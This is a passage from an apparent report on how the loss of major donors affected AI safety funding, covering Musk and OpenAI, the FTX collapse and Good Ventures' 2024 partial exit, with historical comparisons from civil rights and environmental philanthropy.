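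Musk openly used his money as leverage, and OpenAI's leaders resisted. They had other sources of money, including Hoffman and a three-year, $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had made earlier that year. The grant came to $10 million a year, not much less than Musk's average annual giving.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, about five months after he threatened to stop funding it. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he left after failing to persuade the other leaders to adopt his plans. In one of the published emails, he had recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose income could pay for the research.

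In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, about 26 times the lower estimate of Musk's gifts.

OpenAI's leaders were discussing a for-profit structure while Musk was still a donor, and he was prepared to accept one if he controlled it. This timing counts against the view that OpenAI became a company because it lost Musk as a donor. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was already thinking about turning the non-profit into a company without Musk in late 2017, when he wrote in a private journal that doing so would be wrong. The journal later became evidence in the lawsuit.

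Losing Musk probably affected when OpenAI changed its structure and who benefited. Microsoft's first investment was the same size as the original pledge, so OpenAI could have put off looking for investors if its backers had paid the pledge in full, though not for long if its estimate of needing billions a year was right. Musk's departure also left the remaining founders free to choose a structure in which he had no power. OpenAI then came to depend on Microsoft for both money and computers, and Microsoft, unlike a donor, expected a return.

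Musk sued in 2024, accusing Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. At the trial, his lawyer told jurors that the two men "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk "didn't get his way" and had sued only after starting a competing AI company, xAI.

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise to Musk, their donor. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims as "untimely", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved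 the right to appeal.

The outcome shows that a donor may have little control over money already given. While Musk was still donating, he could at least threaten to stop. He had three years to sue, and no juror accepted his argument that this period should start when he discovered the alleged misconduct.

### The FTX collapse

When the FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, it said it hoped to give at least $100 million that year and could in principle give up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term problems. It also gave more than a hundred outside people budgets from which to recommend grants. Its AI safety grants totaled about $32 million by August, which was a large sum for the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the field $33 million in all of 2023, according to Manifund.

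Grantees had about a week's warning. On 2 November a news report raised doubts about the finances of FTX's sister trading firm, and FTX customers soon rushed to withdraw their money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already hired staff or turned down other jobs because the fund had promised them money.

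Some also risked having to return money they had already spent. In an American bankruptcy, the people winding up a company can try to recover gifts it made while insolvent, even if the recipient acted honestly, because the company received nothing of equivalent value. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a technical non-profit, chose to return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. FTX's lawyers also sought information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

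In the donor-loss formula, the worst case is losing all future income from a donor, but an organisation that has to repay a gift it has already spent loses more than that.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people and organisations that had lost FTX money and worked on long-term risks. It was the obvious funder to step in, but it had just paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much more selective to be. With the Future Fund gone, more good applicants were competing for Open Philanthropy's money, and its own donors had become poorer because Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value during 2022. Cryptocurrencies also crashed that year, so the two largest fortunes behind AI safety shrank at about the same time, for partly shared reasons.

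Open Philanthropy did not replace all of the Future Fund's programs at full size. The Future Fund had launched an essay contest on the future of AI with individual prizes of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy later ran a similar contest with prizes totaling $225,000. The smaller contest may have produced equally good essays, but anyone who had planned a year's work around the original prize could now win far less.

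The rescue also made the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz later wrote that the field seemed to be gaining a real range of donors when FTX arrived, and that he became fixated on the lack of donors again once FTX was gone. Others had also stopped worrying about it too early. In the same discussion, a former sceptic of "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate) regretted having discouraged people from it before 2022.

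FTX and its sister firm also invested $500 million in Anthropic, buying shares in a $580 million funding round in the spring of 2022. Anthropic had received the money before FTX collapsed, so it did not face the same shortfall as groups waiting for promised grants. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped to repay creditors. Counting the investment as lost safety funding would treat it as a gift and exaggerate FTX's AI safety giving more than tenfold.

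The damage to trust is harder to measure. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to survey people in the movement. It estimated that the FTX crisis had cut their satisfaction with the community by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. Most respondents still trusted the movement's organisations, but over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. People who had left in disgust were less likely to answer, so the true loss may have been larger. The survey covered effective altruism as a whole, so it cannot show how much trust AI safety researchers lost.

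The damage to FTX's reputation spread to other donors. Moskovitz complained that the existence of a second foundation had not protected him, because outsiders now saw him as another follower of Sam Bankman-Fried's worldview. Donors with entirely separate fortunes can still share reputational risk if the public sees them as members of one movement.

### Good Ventures in June 2024

Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said it would keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and it told grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

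Even these small percentages were large sums relative to what other donors gave. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, so its 2024 total was roughly $650 million. After subtracting a little over $100 million from other donors, 5% of the rest is about $27 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and if that is the right base for the 10% limit, the AI part of the exit was at most about $17 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the next most obvious funder to apply to, gave a little over $19 million in its main round that year, so replacing $17 million would have taken nearly the whole round.

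Good Ventures did not publish a list of the sub-causes. Benjamin Todd drew up his own list for AI safety:

- Republican-leaning think tanks
- work on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally
- the rationality community, a network around the discussion site LessWrong that includes MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure
- outreach to high-school students.

Good Ventures also left some animal welfare work, including work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

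Good Ventures told the immediately affected grantees before the announcement. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to them for the "negative surprise" and acknowledged that such heavy reliance on one funder was a structural risk. Other groups had to guess whether they were affected, and donors who might have wanted to fill the gaps had to guess where those gaps were.

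Other donors replaced some of the lost funding. The Navigation Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026, but the organisation's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals lacked secure funding. In AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, partly because many good applicants had lost access to Good Ventures funding. Todd still thought Lightcone faced a major shortfall.

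Todd estimated that the excluded groups could reach only about a quarter of the money, and he thought they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round. If Good Ventures would fund any project that does ten units of good per million dollars, an excluded project would need to do between 15 and 30. A project that did 12 would go unfunded only because it was excluded.

Together, the two rough estimates imply that the excluded groups had more than a quarter of the good projects, at least in Todd's judgement. If they had offered only a quarter, a quarter of the money would have been enough to fund them at the normal bar, rather than a higher one. Someone who thinks less of the rationality community would find a smaller gap.

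#### Moskovitz's reasons

Good Ventures officially said that its leaders were overstretched because every new area took time and energy, and that they wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. Critics found this puzzling because Open Philanthropy's staff did most of the work. Moskovitz gave a fuller account in the public discussion that followed.

Moskovitz felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, and said he no longer wanted to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. Delegating the choice of grants did not help, because outsiders blamed him anyway. People in San Francisco associated him with a controversial district attorney he had not voted for, because he had once made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported the attorney.

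He also disagreed with Open Philanthropy, and wrote that he did not trust its judgement enough to defer to it in these areas. Attempts to remove individual grants with "a scalpel" had failed, he wrote, because he could not predict which ones he would regret. He accepted that the broader cut might leave good opportunities unfunded.

Moskovitz repeatedly objected when people summarised all this as a fear of bad publicity. He argued that attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were limited too, and said he was anxious about retribution for his national political work. Most people would find it reasonable for a donor to decline to fund things he dislikes. Berger suggested that grantees might benefit too, because a wider set of funders could make these fields more stable in the long run.

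#### Habryka's criticism

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave a harsher account in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project had to be obviously safe for reputation, not just low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

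Habryka is well informed, but he had lost funding and is a long-standing critic of Open Philanthropy. The hosts described the episode as one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response. One listener objected in the podcast's comments that the reputation story left out the other reasons Moskovitz had given. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline and was frustrated mainly with particular misreadings.

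Habryka also argued that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain associations rather than withdrawn from topics, so that an organisation connected with the rationality community could not get money even for work on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported. Moskovitz largely conceded the practical point, replying that "broad strokes" were needed to reduce the number of areas causing trouble. His concession is strong evidence, because he had good reason to deny the claim if it was false.

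The evidence is weaker for Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund American policy work even slightly right of centre. A senior figure in effective altruism replied, "This is false", and others pointed to past grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. Those grants were for other causes, and at least the second came before the period Habryka was describing. Good Ventures later decided to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, which suggests that it had previously restricted such funding, though perhaps not completely.

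On self-censorship, Moskovitz trusted Habryka's sense of what Open Philanthropy's staff felt and believed over his own, since he did not work in their office. He accepted that his decisions were having "a chilling effect", said he had not intended one, and promised to try to reduce it. Donors rarely admit this, but his admission relied on a critic's impression of Open Philanthropy's staff, so it does not show whether any grantees had changed their work.

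The two men also agreed that the field needed more donors. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to help new funders give money away, and had declined to pay for its development. A commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay, since the system already distributed his money. Habryka replied that it was meant to attract other donors. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He added that his apparent power came from grantees' lack of other funders, not from formal control, which is very close to Emerson's definition of power.

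### The partial reversal

On 1 October 2025, about 16 months after the exit, Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-run future, case by case. He did not mention the rationality community or invertebrate welfare.

Neither Berger nor Good Ventures gave a detailed reason. Republicans had won the White House and Congress in the meantime, which made conservative policy groups more useful to anyone trying to influence American AI law. Berger thought the effect would be modest, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors by then.

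In 2026 Moskovitz started giving through channels that Open Philanthropy's successor did not run. He co-funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and joined a grant platform that Habryka had built, partly from the software developed for Lightspeed. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the launch announcement, describes Moskovitz as a tentative funder who would give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

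Donors on Lightcone Commons control their own money but cannot block one another's grants. Its first evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which is on Todd's list of excluded groups. Moskovitz can choose whose advice to follow, so joining does not commit him to funding what they recommend. But two years earlier he had written that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, and he is now a major funder of a platform run by one of that community's most prominent members.

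The reversal came too late for some groups. A researcher who takes a job at an AI company after losing a grant may not return when the donor changes his mind. Other donors also had little reason to build expertise in an area that Good Ventures might soon dominate again.

### Comparing the departures

| | Musk and OpenAI | FTX | Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of departure | Break over control | Total loss | Partial exit |
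| Money involved | $38–45 million paid towards a shared $1 billion pledge | About $32 million for AI safety by August 2022, plus unpaid promises | Probably at most $17 million a year in AI safety |
| Warning | About five months from threat to departure | About a week | Private notice to some grantees |
| Who filled the gap | Hoffman and other donors, then Microsoft | Open Philanthropy, in part | Tallinn and smaller donors, in part |
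| What changed | A capped-profit company opened in 2019 | The fund closed and some grantees repaid money | Excluded groups faced a higher bar, until a partial reversal |

Money from Moskovitz and Tuna softened the effects of the first two withdrawals. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant made OpenAI less dependent on Musk, and its emergency funding helped some of FTX's grantees continue their work. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna were themselves withdrawing from part of the field, and no other donor had committed a comparable fortune to it. A complete exit by Good Ventures would therefore be much worse than the loss of FTX's funding in 2022 suggests. The partial exit is also a poor guide, because Good Ventures kept funding most of the field and other donors had to replace only a small part of its money.

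Musk's break with OpenAI had the greatest consequences, although he had given a modest sum. He and the other leaders disagreed about who should control the organisation, and a new donor could not have settled that. Unlike most safety groups, OpenAI could also raise money from investors who hoped to profit from its research. A think tank that lost its main donor over a similar disagreement would have had to find another or close.

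Most of this does not show up in funding totals for the whole field. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025, more than ten times the largest plausible AI exit. But the extra money went to groups that Good Ventures was willing to support, so it did not help a conservative think tank that had just become ineligible. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of what outside donors gave before the renaming went to global health, so the growth in their giving is also a poor guide.

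OpenAI's income grew enormously after Musk left, but investors now had a claim on its profits, a harm that its budget alone would not show. When smaller organisations lose a donor, the losses missing from their budgets are mostly people and projects, and finding them would mean following the donor's former grantees for several years. If the donor is large enough, even the field's total funding can fall, as it did in nuclear security when the MacArthur Foundation left.

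## Historical case: civil rights

Historians of the American civil rights movement can check claims about donors against private letters and board minutes, which researchers rarely have for AI safety. Their longest argument is about the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Francis believes the Fund steered the NAACP away from fighting lynching and towards the lawsuits over segregated schools that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against school segregation. In her account, the movement won its most famous legal victory on school segregation, which its leaders had not considered the most urgent issue.

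The Fund's money came from Charles Garland, a 21-year-old Harvard student who initially refused an inheritance of about $1 million in 1920. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022) describes how Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it to a board of left-wing activists. The Fund opened in 1922, and stock market gains later raised its resources to nearly $2 million. Garland had told the board not to use conditions to control its grantees' policies.

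### Lynching and schools

The NAACP began a large campaign against lynching in 1916. It investigated killings, published what it found, and lobbied for a federal anti-lynching bill that passed the House but not the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, a case that arose from death sentences against twelve Black men in Arkansas. The Supreme Court ruled that a trial dominated by a mob was unfair.

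The Fund's first two grants to the NAACP, $2,500 in 1922 and $865.50 in 1923, paid for newspaper advertisements supporting the bill. According to Francis, no foundation or individual had previously given the NAACP as much as $1,000. The organisation relied mainly on its members' contributions. After *Moore*, it wanted a legal defence fund of $25,000 to $50,000, but the defence fund had reached only $1,068 by 1924.

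James Weldon Johnson ran the NAACP in the 1920s while serving on the Fund's board, as Witt (2020) explains in draft chapters of a book on the Fund. He was the board's only Black member. In 1924 he sent his colleagues five recommendations for helping Black Americans, beginning with more work against lynching and ending with a fairer division of public school money.

In May 1929 Morris Ernst, a lawyer and the Fund's treasurer, complained that the board had no clear purpose. The board stopped accepting applications and resolved to fund only projects that its own members or committees sponsored. Francis considers this the turning point, because the Fund had responded to grantees' plans and now began designing plans for them.

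That October a committee of Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett proposed giving the NAACP roughly $300,000 for a campaign over schools, voting, railways and juries. It allotted $10,000 to lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The committee then had to cut the plan to $100,000.

Francis relies heavily on letters from March 1930. Ernst scolded Walter White, who was handling the proposal for the NAACP, for being slow with cost estimates. White asked Johnson for advice. Johnson replied that Ernst probably wanted "the legalistic ones" among the possible plans, "but you ought to make ours". White then asked Ernst exactly what he wanted, and two weeks later sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested", adding that he had "no pride of authorship". Francis interprets the delay as quiet resistance and the draft as a reluctant surrender.

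The board approved the $100,000 by six votes to five. The money was for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway carriages, juries and housing, with nothing for a campaign against lynching. A joint committee of three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP would oversee the money.

To measure the change in the NAACP's agenda, Francis sorted the minutes of its board meetings from 1911 to 1940 by subject. Racial violence came up more often than labour, education or voting in every year until 1931. Education then rose sharply and came to dominate the agenda.

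### Did the Fund capture the NAACP?

The letters show that White adapted the proposal to suit Ernst. They are weaker evidence that he gave up anti-lynching work for education against his will, because the passages Francis quotes concern costs and how legalistic the plan should be. Neither White nor Johnson objects in them to working on education. Francis also cites a list of NAACP activities from January 1930, in which White put the Arkansas case first and left out education, and she takes this as a sign of disapproval. But Johnson had asked him about the NAACP's work on labour, and the Arkansas case began with an attack on Black sharecroppers who were forming a union.

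Johnson's role is a bigger problem for her account. He led the grantee, sat on the funder's board and belonged to the committee that designed the grant. In his June 1930 outline of the programme, he proposed attacking the unequal division of school money first. If he voted on the grant, his vote was enough to decide it.

Francis replies that a lone Black director had to be careful when he disagreed with more privileged white colleagues, so historians should not take the Fund's records as proof of what Black leaders wanted. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the claim of capture harder to test, because even Johnson's agreement can then count as a sign of pressure.

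John Fabian Witt, whose book *The Radical Fund* appeared in 2025, once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), he instead calls the relationship "mutual remaking", in which Black organisations and labour organisers learned from each other. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025) also argues that the lawsuits were part of a plan to organise Black workers, who would be in a stronger position with better schooling and legal protection from violence. Adams (2025), in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, quotes Witt's account of Johnson and White making this case to the Fund. They said that Black workers did not dare to organise, and that giving money to unions would not change that.

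On Witt's reading, Johnson and White found a way to interest a labour-minded funder in the NAACP's work. Francis would say that fitting the work to the funder is the problem. To settle this, we would need to know what Johnson and White would have done with an unconditional $100,000. Johnson's 1924 list is the best evidence we have, and it favours Francis, but it was five years old when the Fund started designing the grant.

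The Depression explains part of the change. It wiped out much of the Fund's wealth, and the NAACP eventually received barely $30,000. In 1933 the committee asked for $20,000 to fight discrimination in schools and transport, and the board approved half. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's lawyer, then decided that $10,000 could not support a national campaign on both, so he concentrated on schools. The Fund's preferences may explain why the plan omitted lynching, but lack of money explains why the NAACP pursued only one of the plan's four subjects.

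According to Witt, the lawsuits used only 3% of the money the Fund paid out in its 20 years, but the NAACP had few other large donors. As Emerson's theory implies, a grant that matters little to the funder can still give it a good deal of power over the recipient.

Garland, the ultimate donor, did not want this outcome. He thought the grants to the NAACP were not radical enough, and Baldwin voted with the Communists and their allies who wanted to fund other groups. If anyone captured the NAACP, it was a narrow majority of the intermediary's board. In AI safety too, a few advisers with firm views may pose a greater risk to a grantee than the donor does.

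Bhargava (2026), in *A Lightning Strike of a Lineage*, thinks each side influenced the other. He admires the Fund for letting activists decide where money went, though he admits this created conflicts of interest. He is president of a foundation, so he has an interest in showing that foundations can help radical movements. Dudziak (2025), in *What Money Can Do*, likes Witt's book but does not want today's rich to copy the Fund. She would rather they gave their money away without a master plan.

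Francis shows that the Fund helped shape the proposal and that the NAACP's agenda changed soon afterwards. Her evidence suggests that the NAACP's leaders gave up their own priorities under pressure, but Johnson was involved on both sides, so Witt's reading is also possible.

### Which groups the money favoured

By the 1960s the movement had enough national organisations for researchers to compare their incomes. Haines's 1984 study covered the years from 1957 to 1970, and his later book went back to 1952. A review of the book in Southern Changes lists the seven organisations he compared, from moderate to radical:

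1. the National Urban League
2. the NAACP
3. the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, by then a separate organisation
4. the Southern Regional Council
5. Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC)
6. the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE)
7. the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

The moderates' outside income rose as the radicals became more militant, so the radicals did not frighten donors away from the whole cause. However, Haines acknowledged that the income records have many gaps.

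In their 1986 study of channelling, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert concluded that foundations mostly responded to the wave of Black protest rather than starting it, and then favoured moderate and professional groups. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes a similar judgement from Jenkins's later work with Abigail Halcli, that foundation money was "overwhelmingly reactive".

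The Taconic and Field Foundations were among the exceptions. They paid for much of the Voter Education Project, which registered Black voters in the South. NCRP's 2023 report on early funders, *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement*, notes that in 1959 there was no sign that Congress would pass a strong civil rights law. Donors who supported the movement then were taking a risk.

The timing fits two explanations. Foundations may have paid moderates to contain the radicals, or protest may have convinced them that the cause mattered, and they then chose the groups that were easiest to fund. The Ford Foundation, then by far the largest in the country, probably did both. According to an essay by the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans grew from 2.5% of Ford's domestic spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970. The National Urban League was receiving just over $4 million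 a year by then, while SNCC never got anything.

Ford's own papers contain evidence that it wanted to moderate the movement. In a 1965 report, Christopher Edley, its first Black programme officer, hoped to "reduce the dominant role of the man in the street". But Edley also thought that SCLC, CORE and SNCC could not provide steady leadership, and another Ford officer later complained about SCLC's "extraordinarily poor planning". A foundation that cared only about good management might have chosen many of the same grantees. Haines's comparison also cannot easily separate the effect of militant protest from that of other changes, such as the passage of the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and McGeorge Bundy's arrival as Ford's president in 1966.

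Donors who favour one kind of group could harm a movement even if those groups do excellent work. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, found that the movement was more likely to win the policies it wanted when its organisations used a wider range of tactics. They also found that diversity depended partly on how much money the movement had, so a donor who favours moderates might still increase diversity if the movement would otherwise have no donor.

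### Donors leave SNCC and CORE

According to the SNCC Digital Gateway, SNCC raised much of its money from liberals in New York through house parties, benefit concerts and letters. It had many donors, and none provided a share of its funding close to Good Ventures' share of AI safety funding. But in August 1966 the New York Times published an article on SNCC and black power that drew on a disputed internal paper and, according to the Gateway, misrepresented the organisation's views. Many white donors withdrew their support after the article appeared.

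JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support; Charged with Anti-Semitism*, a news report from the period, gives figures for the drop in contributions to two civil rights groups. The director of SNCC's New York office said contributions were 40 to 45 per cent below normal for the time of year. Contributions to SCLC, which got 70 per cent of its money from white liberals, fell from $1.5 million in 1965 to under $1 million in 1966. In a 1966 fundraising letter, CORE warned that a wedge was being driven between civil rights groups and "their traditional white liberal support".

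SNCC's donors read the same newspapers and had similar political views, so their giving was correlated. A count of them in 1965 would have given a very misleading idea of how secure the organization's income was.

SCLC's loss also complicates Haines's finding. King's organisation had not adopted the black power slogan, yet it lost at least a third of its contributions, while JTA reported that less militant groups kept receiving money. Radicals may have helped the Urban League and hurt SCLC, which nervous donors saw as more like the radicals. King had also taken his campaign to Chicago that year, and one person quoted by JTA thought that donors who had been generous towards the South were less generous when the problem was closer to home.

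SNCC did not survive the early 1970s, and the Civil Rights Movement Archive's *Congress of Racial Equality (CORE)*, a history by movement veterans, dates CORE's decline to 1966–68. Loss of money was only part of the reason. According to an essay in New Politics, SNCC lost experienced white staff as well as donations because of its turn to black power, but violence and secret repression by the police, vigilantes and others probably did more to destroy it. Donors and staff left over the same dispute, so a fall in income before a collapse does not show that the lost income caused it.

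### The Ford grants and the 1969 tax law

In 1967 the Ford Foundation gave CORE's Cleveland chapter a grant that paid partly for registering voters in the city's Black neighbourhoods. The Rockefeller Archive Center puts the grant at $475,000. *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election* (2021), published by the conservative think tank Capital Research Center, quotes $175,000 from Ford's annual report for that year, so the larger sum may include later payments. A few months after the grant, Carl Stokes won the city's mayoral election and became the first Black mayor of a major American city. Opponents accused Ford of deciding the result.

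The Ford Foundation's staff had hoped to draw a militant group into what they called "constructive action". Many of the foundation's critics saw only that it was paying militants. White supremacists called for a boycott of Ford cars, although the foundation was independent of the car company.

According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*, Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had been investigating foundations since 1961, mainly because he thought rich families were using them to avoid tax and control businesses. A Treasury report in 1965 cleared most foundations of wrongdoing but proposed a ban on deals that benefited donors and a limit on how much of a company a foundation could own.

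When hearings opened in February 1969, Patman brought up the Cleveland grant and about $131,000 in Ford awards to former aides of the late Senator Robert F. Kennedy, according to Capital Research Center. Bundy defended the grants badly, which he attributed partly to being tired. That December, President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act, which taxed foundations' investment income, required them to pay out a minimum each year, limited their shareholdings, and sharply restricted their role in elections. It also required them to get advance approval from the tax authorities for how they chose individuals for grants.

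Stanley Katz, a historian at Princeton, has called the law a backlash against Ford, but Capital Research Center questions this interpretation. Each seems to be right about part of the law. The Treasury had proposed most of the financial rules two years before the Cleveland grant, and the public was angry in 1969 that some millionaires paid no tax. But the rules on elections and on grants to individuals closely match Ford's two most criticised programmes.

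One of the election rules limits concentrated funding. A foundation can still earmark money for a voter registration drive, but only if the group running it is non-partisan, works in at least five states, and gets no more than a quarter of its support from any one tax-exempt organisation. Ford could not have funded a drive like Cleveland's under that rule.

The law applied to every private foundation, including those that had never funded CORE. Ford moved further towards funding lawsuits, and by 1976 it had spent nearly $31 million on public interest law. The law was not the only reason, because Ford had begun this shift in 1967 and its evaluators thought money for test cases achieved more than money for housing.

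### How far the comparison holds

The NAACP had a mass membership, which most AI safety organisations lack. Members' contributions gave it some income that no foundation controlled, and letters from its local branches recorded what members cared about, so Francis can compare their wishes with the Fund's. Nobody could make that comparison for Epoch AI, which has no members. But a membership offers limited protection from donors' influence, because the NAACP's membership could not pay for the legal campaign it wanted.

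Black Americans also knew from experience what lynching was, and could tell a donor that stopping it was more urgent than funding schools. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no survivors to tell a donor that they are funding the wrong research. People whom AI has already harmed, for instance by unfairly rejecting their job applications, are more likely to find allies in the AI ethics community than among the grantees of Moskovitz or Tallinn.

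Most of the civil rights movement's white donors were outside the group being harmed, so they could stop giving in 1966 without endangering themselves. Moskovitz and Tallinn would be as exposed to an AI catastrophe as anyone else, which gives them a stronger reason to keep giving and to want the work to succeed. They could still disagree with grantees about what would help, and any AI shares they own give them an opposing financial incentive.

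Jenkins and Eckert's finding that patronage followed protest does not fit early AI safety. Patrons paid for research and institutions years before anyone protested outside AI companies, so in 2015 there was hardly a protest movement for them to channel. The comparison may fit better now that groups such as PauseAI exist.

SNCC's experience applies more easily to AI safety because it did not depend on race or on a mass membership. An AI safety group with fifty donors from the effective altruism movement could lose most of them after one scandal, much as SNCC lost many of its donors after one newspaper article.

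## Historical case: environmentalism

American environmental groups can apply to dozens of large foundations, so no single donor has been as important to their movement as Moskovitz and Tuna are to AI safety. But from 2007 several of the largest foundations followed the same plan for dealing with climate change, so for a few years the movement's funding was less varied than the number of funders made it look.

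### Which groups the foundations paid for

The sociologists Robert Brulle and Craig Jenkins published a study of foundation grants to environmental groups in 2005. In an interview in *Foundations and the Environmental Movement* (Barker, 2010), Daniel Faber, who co-edited the book containing the study, said its main finding was that more than 85% of the money went to politically moderate organisations. Most of these gave members little part in their work and preferred lobbying and lawsuits to protest. Faber, who calls himself an eco-Marxist, thinks this pattern held back a more radical movement.

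Other research supports Faber's finding. Jenkins and colleagues, including Brulle, compared grants made between 1961 and 2000 with a list of the environmental groups active in those years. Over half the money went to the top 20 recipients. In 2000, only a little over 5% went to environmental justice groups, which fight pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods, and to other alternatives to mainstream environmentalism.

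Brulle and Jenkins also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Maintaining Local Autonomy in the US EJM*, that after citizens mobilise around a threat, foundations become interested and then attach conditions to their funding that make groups take up work they would not otherwise have done. They called this channelling, but it is closer to movement capture. Totals of how much each group received cannot establish that capture occurred.

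The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Environmental Grant Makers Favor Large Nonprofits, Study Finds* (2012) reported a watchdog's finding that half of foundations' environmental money went to national groups with budgets of at least $5 million, which made up 2% of all environmental groups. This does not prove favouritism, because groups of that size may well do more than half of the movement's spending. The watchdog's finding that 11% of the money supported grassroots advocacy and organising is stronger evidence of it.

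*Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency* (Delfin and Tang, 2007) found no consistent preference for big national organisations among foundations in California. It called the pattern of giving "much more complicated than the sweeping assertions" in earlier research. One state is a small sample compared with forty years of national grants, but the result is a reason not to assume that all foundations behave alike.

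### Design to Win

Some foundations had been pooling their climate money since 1991, when Rockefeller, Pew and MacArthur set up an intermediary called the Energy Foundation. According to *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet 2018), this let grantees apply to one place instead of pitching to several funders, and kept the donors from paying for the same thing twice. The Energy Foundation takes credit for helping to pass renewable energy requirements in dozens of states. Critics alleged that it warned grantees who questioned its policy goals that they might lose their funding.

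In 2006 a group of foundations hired the consultancy California Environmental Associates to work out where donations would do most to cut emissions. The Packard, Hewlett, Doris Duke, Joyce, Oak and Energy foundations sponsored the resulting report, *Design to Win* (2007). The firm consulted more than 150 experts, listed possible interventions, and estimated the cost and carbon savings of each. It gave priority to those that would prevent new coal plants, factories and buildings from locking in decades of emissions.

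The consultants' main policy recommendation was cap and trade, in which the government limits total carbon emissions and issues permits for that amount. Companies that pollute less can sell their spare permits to companies that pollute more. The consultants estimated climate giving at about $200 million a year and wanted about $600 million more.

The foundations quickly acted on this by launching ClimateWorks, a second and much larger intermediary, in 2008. Hewlett committed $500 million, which its *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions* describes as the largest grant in the foundation's history. McKnight added $100 million, and its president told reporters that ClimateWorks would promote cap and trade (MPR News, *McKnight contributes $100M to fight climate change*, 2009). Hewlett's president later said that ClimateWorks had started out as "the 800-pound gorilla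 in the field" (*Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*).

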